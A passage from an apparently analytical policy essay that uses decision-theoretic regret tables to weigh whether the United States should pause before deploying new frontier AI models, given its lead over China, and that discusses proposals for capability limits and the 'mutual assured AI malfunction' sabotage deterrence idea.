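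On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI instead proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web reported that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If Kaplan is right, a company could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous, and the country would accept the limit's disadvantages without getting the protection.

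Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would be shaping regulation to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable when the largest companies propose the rules, since evaluators and paperwork burden small competitors more. But a rule that enriches Anthropic can still prevent a disaster, so the objection doesn't settle whether the country would regret waiting. To address the worry about capture, Congress could write the rule without the companies' help.

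None of these proposals guaranteed America a share, because China had agreed to nothing. The option under discussion was a short domestic pause, and the regret from choosing it depends mostly on how far ahead America is.

### How long a wait can the lead bear?

If China doesn't wait and makes full use of the time, a 90-day wait takes up to three months off America's lead. If America is T months ahead and the smallest decisive lead is m months, the wait loses a decisive lead only if T is at least m and T − 3 is less than m. A six-month lead is therefore vulnerable only if m is more than three and no more than six. If m is twelve, America had no decisive lead to lose, and if m is one, its lead is still decisive after the wait.

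In the following table, waiting loses 200 if it gives China a decisive lead, which is the difference between 100 and −100 in the first reconstruction. If it doesn't, the only loss is 5 from delayed benefits. Waiting may also reveal a fault in the new model. The last column shows how large the loss from such a fault must be for waiting to become the better choice.

| American lead | Lead after a 90-day wait | Largest regret from waiting | Waiting is better if it can prevent a loss above |
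|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | China 1 month ahead | 200 | 200 |
| 6 months, if 3 months isn't decisive | 3 months | 200 | 200 |
| 6 months, if 3 months is decisive | 3 months | 5 | 5 |
| 24 months | 21 months | 5 | 5 |

Maxmin gives the same thresholds, because the best achievable utility is 100 whether the danger is China or a fault. Almost any worthwhile safety check justifies the wait with the larger lead, but with the smaller one, the check must be able to prevent harm greater than the difference in utility between winning and losing. Loss of control would be that harmful, at 600 below winning in the earlier figures, but an embarrassing product failure wouldn't.

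In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the strongest American ones, which puts America in the middle rows, where the answer depends on m. Comparisons of public models are only a rough guide to the gap, since the leading American companies had stronger models they hadn't released. The gap could grow because on November 19 a new American rule began to restrict the use of advanced chips in overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Theft or copying could shrink the gap just as quickly.

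Amodei's rule would require a wait each time a much stronger model was ready, so the delays could add up. Two such models a year would mean up to six months of waiting, enough to use up a six-month lead unless America rebuilt it between waits. The loss may be smaller, because people and older models would go on working during each wait, and a rival that learns by copying American models can catch up but can't easily overtake. The calculation would have to be repeated before each wait, using the size of the lead at that time.

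It also matters who estimates the lead. Kuiken's advice to expect a surprise amounts to counting a lead of zero as a possible state, which makes the regret from waiting 200 whatever the public evidence suggests. Better intelligence about Chinese laboratories would help a good deal here, because it could rule out a lead of zero.

Aschenbrenner's essay, the best-known argument for racing, supports a wait of this length. He wanted America to have a healthy lead so that it could use some of it to work on safety, and he mentioned six months. Amodei asks for repeated waits of two to three months. Their remaining disagreement is over whether the lead in late 2026 was large enough to start using some of it this way.

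### Sabotaging the rival's project

A government afraid of losing its lead might slow its rival down instead of speeding up. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that any state that aggressively seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case with strikes on data centers. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

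How sabotage affects the regret ranking depends on its purpose. For example, the United States might have a two-month lead and be deciding whether to wait 90 days, which could prevent a loss of 250. A hawkish official proposes skipping the wait and also sabotaging China's project. That would be worth 160 if China is close behind, because it lengthens the lead, and −250 if the new American model has a hidden fault, because the United States would then have both a faulty model and a hostile rival.

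| Option | China close behind | Hidden fault | Largest regret without sabotage | Largest regret with sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −100 | 100 | 200 | 260 |
| Don't wait | 100 | −150 | 250 | 250 |
| Don't wait, and sabotage | 160 | −250 | n/a | 350 |

Minimax regret recommends waiting if the official's proposal is not among the options. Adding the proposal changes that result, even though the rule does not recommend sabotage either. The option of attacking the rival's laboratories caused the same kind of reversal in the earlier race table. Maxmin recommends waiting with or without the proposal.

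*Superintelligence Strategy* presents sabotage in the opposite role, as protection for countries that hold back. The official's proposal could be replaced with one to wait and to sabotage China's project only if it is about to take the lead. If this option is worth 60 when China is close behind and 90 when there is a fault, it wins under minimax regret, with a largest regret of 40.

It wins only as long as sabotage doesn't lead to war. If planners add a state in which China strikes back, the option's largest regret exceeds the 200 from simply waiting whenever the resulting war is worth less than −100, the utility of coming second. The racing texts describe second place as close to the end of freedom, and on that view a limited war might look like the smaller evil. If, as Fearon thinks, nuclear weapons keep the loser safe, sabotage risks a great deal to avoid a tolerable outcome.

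Deterrence would also have to work in both directions. If China could stop an American project, racing would no longer bring 100, and if America could stop a Chinese one, holding back would no longer bring −100. The gain from winning and the loss from defeat would both be smaller, so America would have less regret from holding back. Mueller describes three ways to discourage attacks on AI projects: protecting the facilities, threatening to retaliate, and giving the rival reasons to be content with the status quo. The threat to retaliate is weakest against covert sabotage, because a government has to know who damaged its data center before it can punish anyone.
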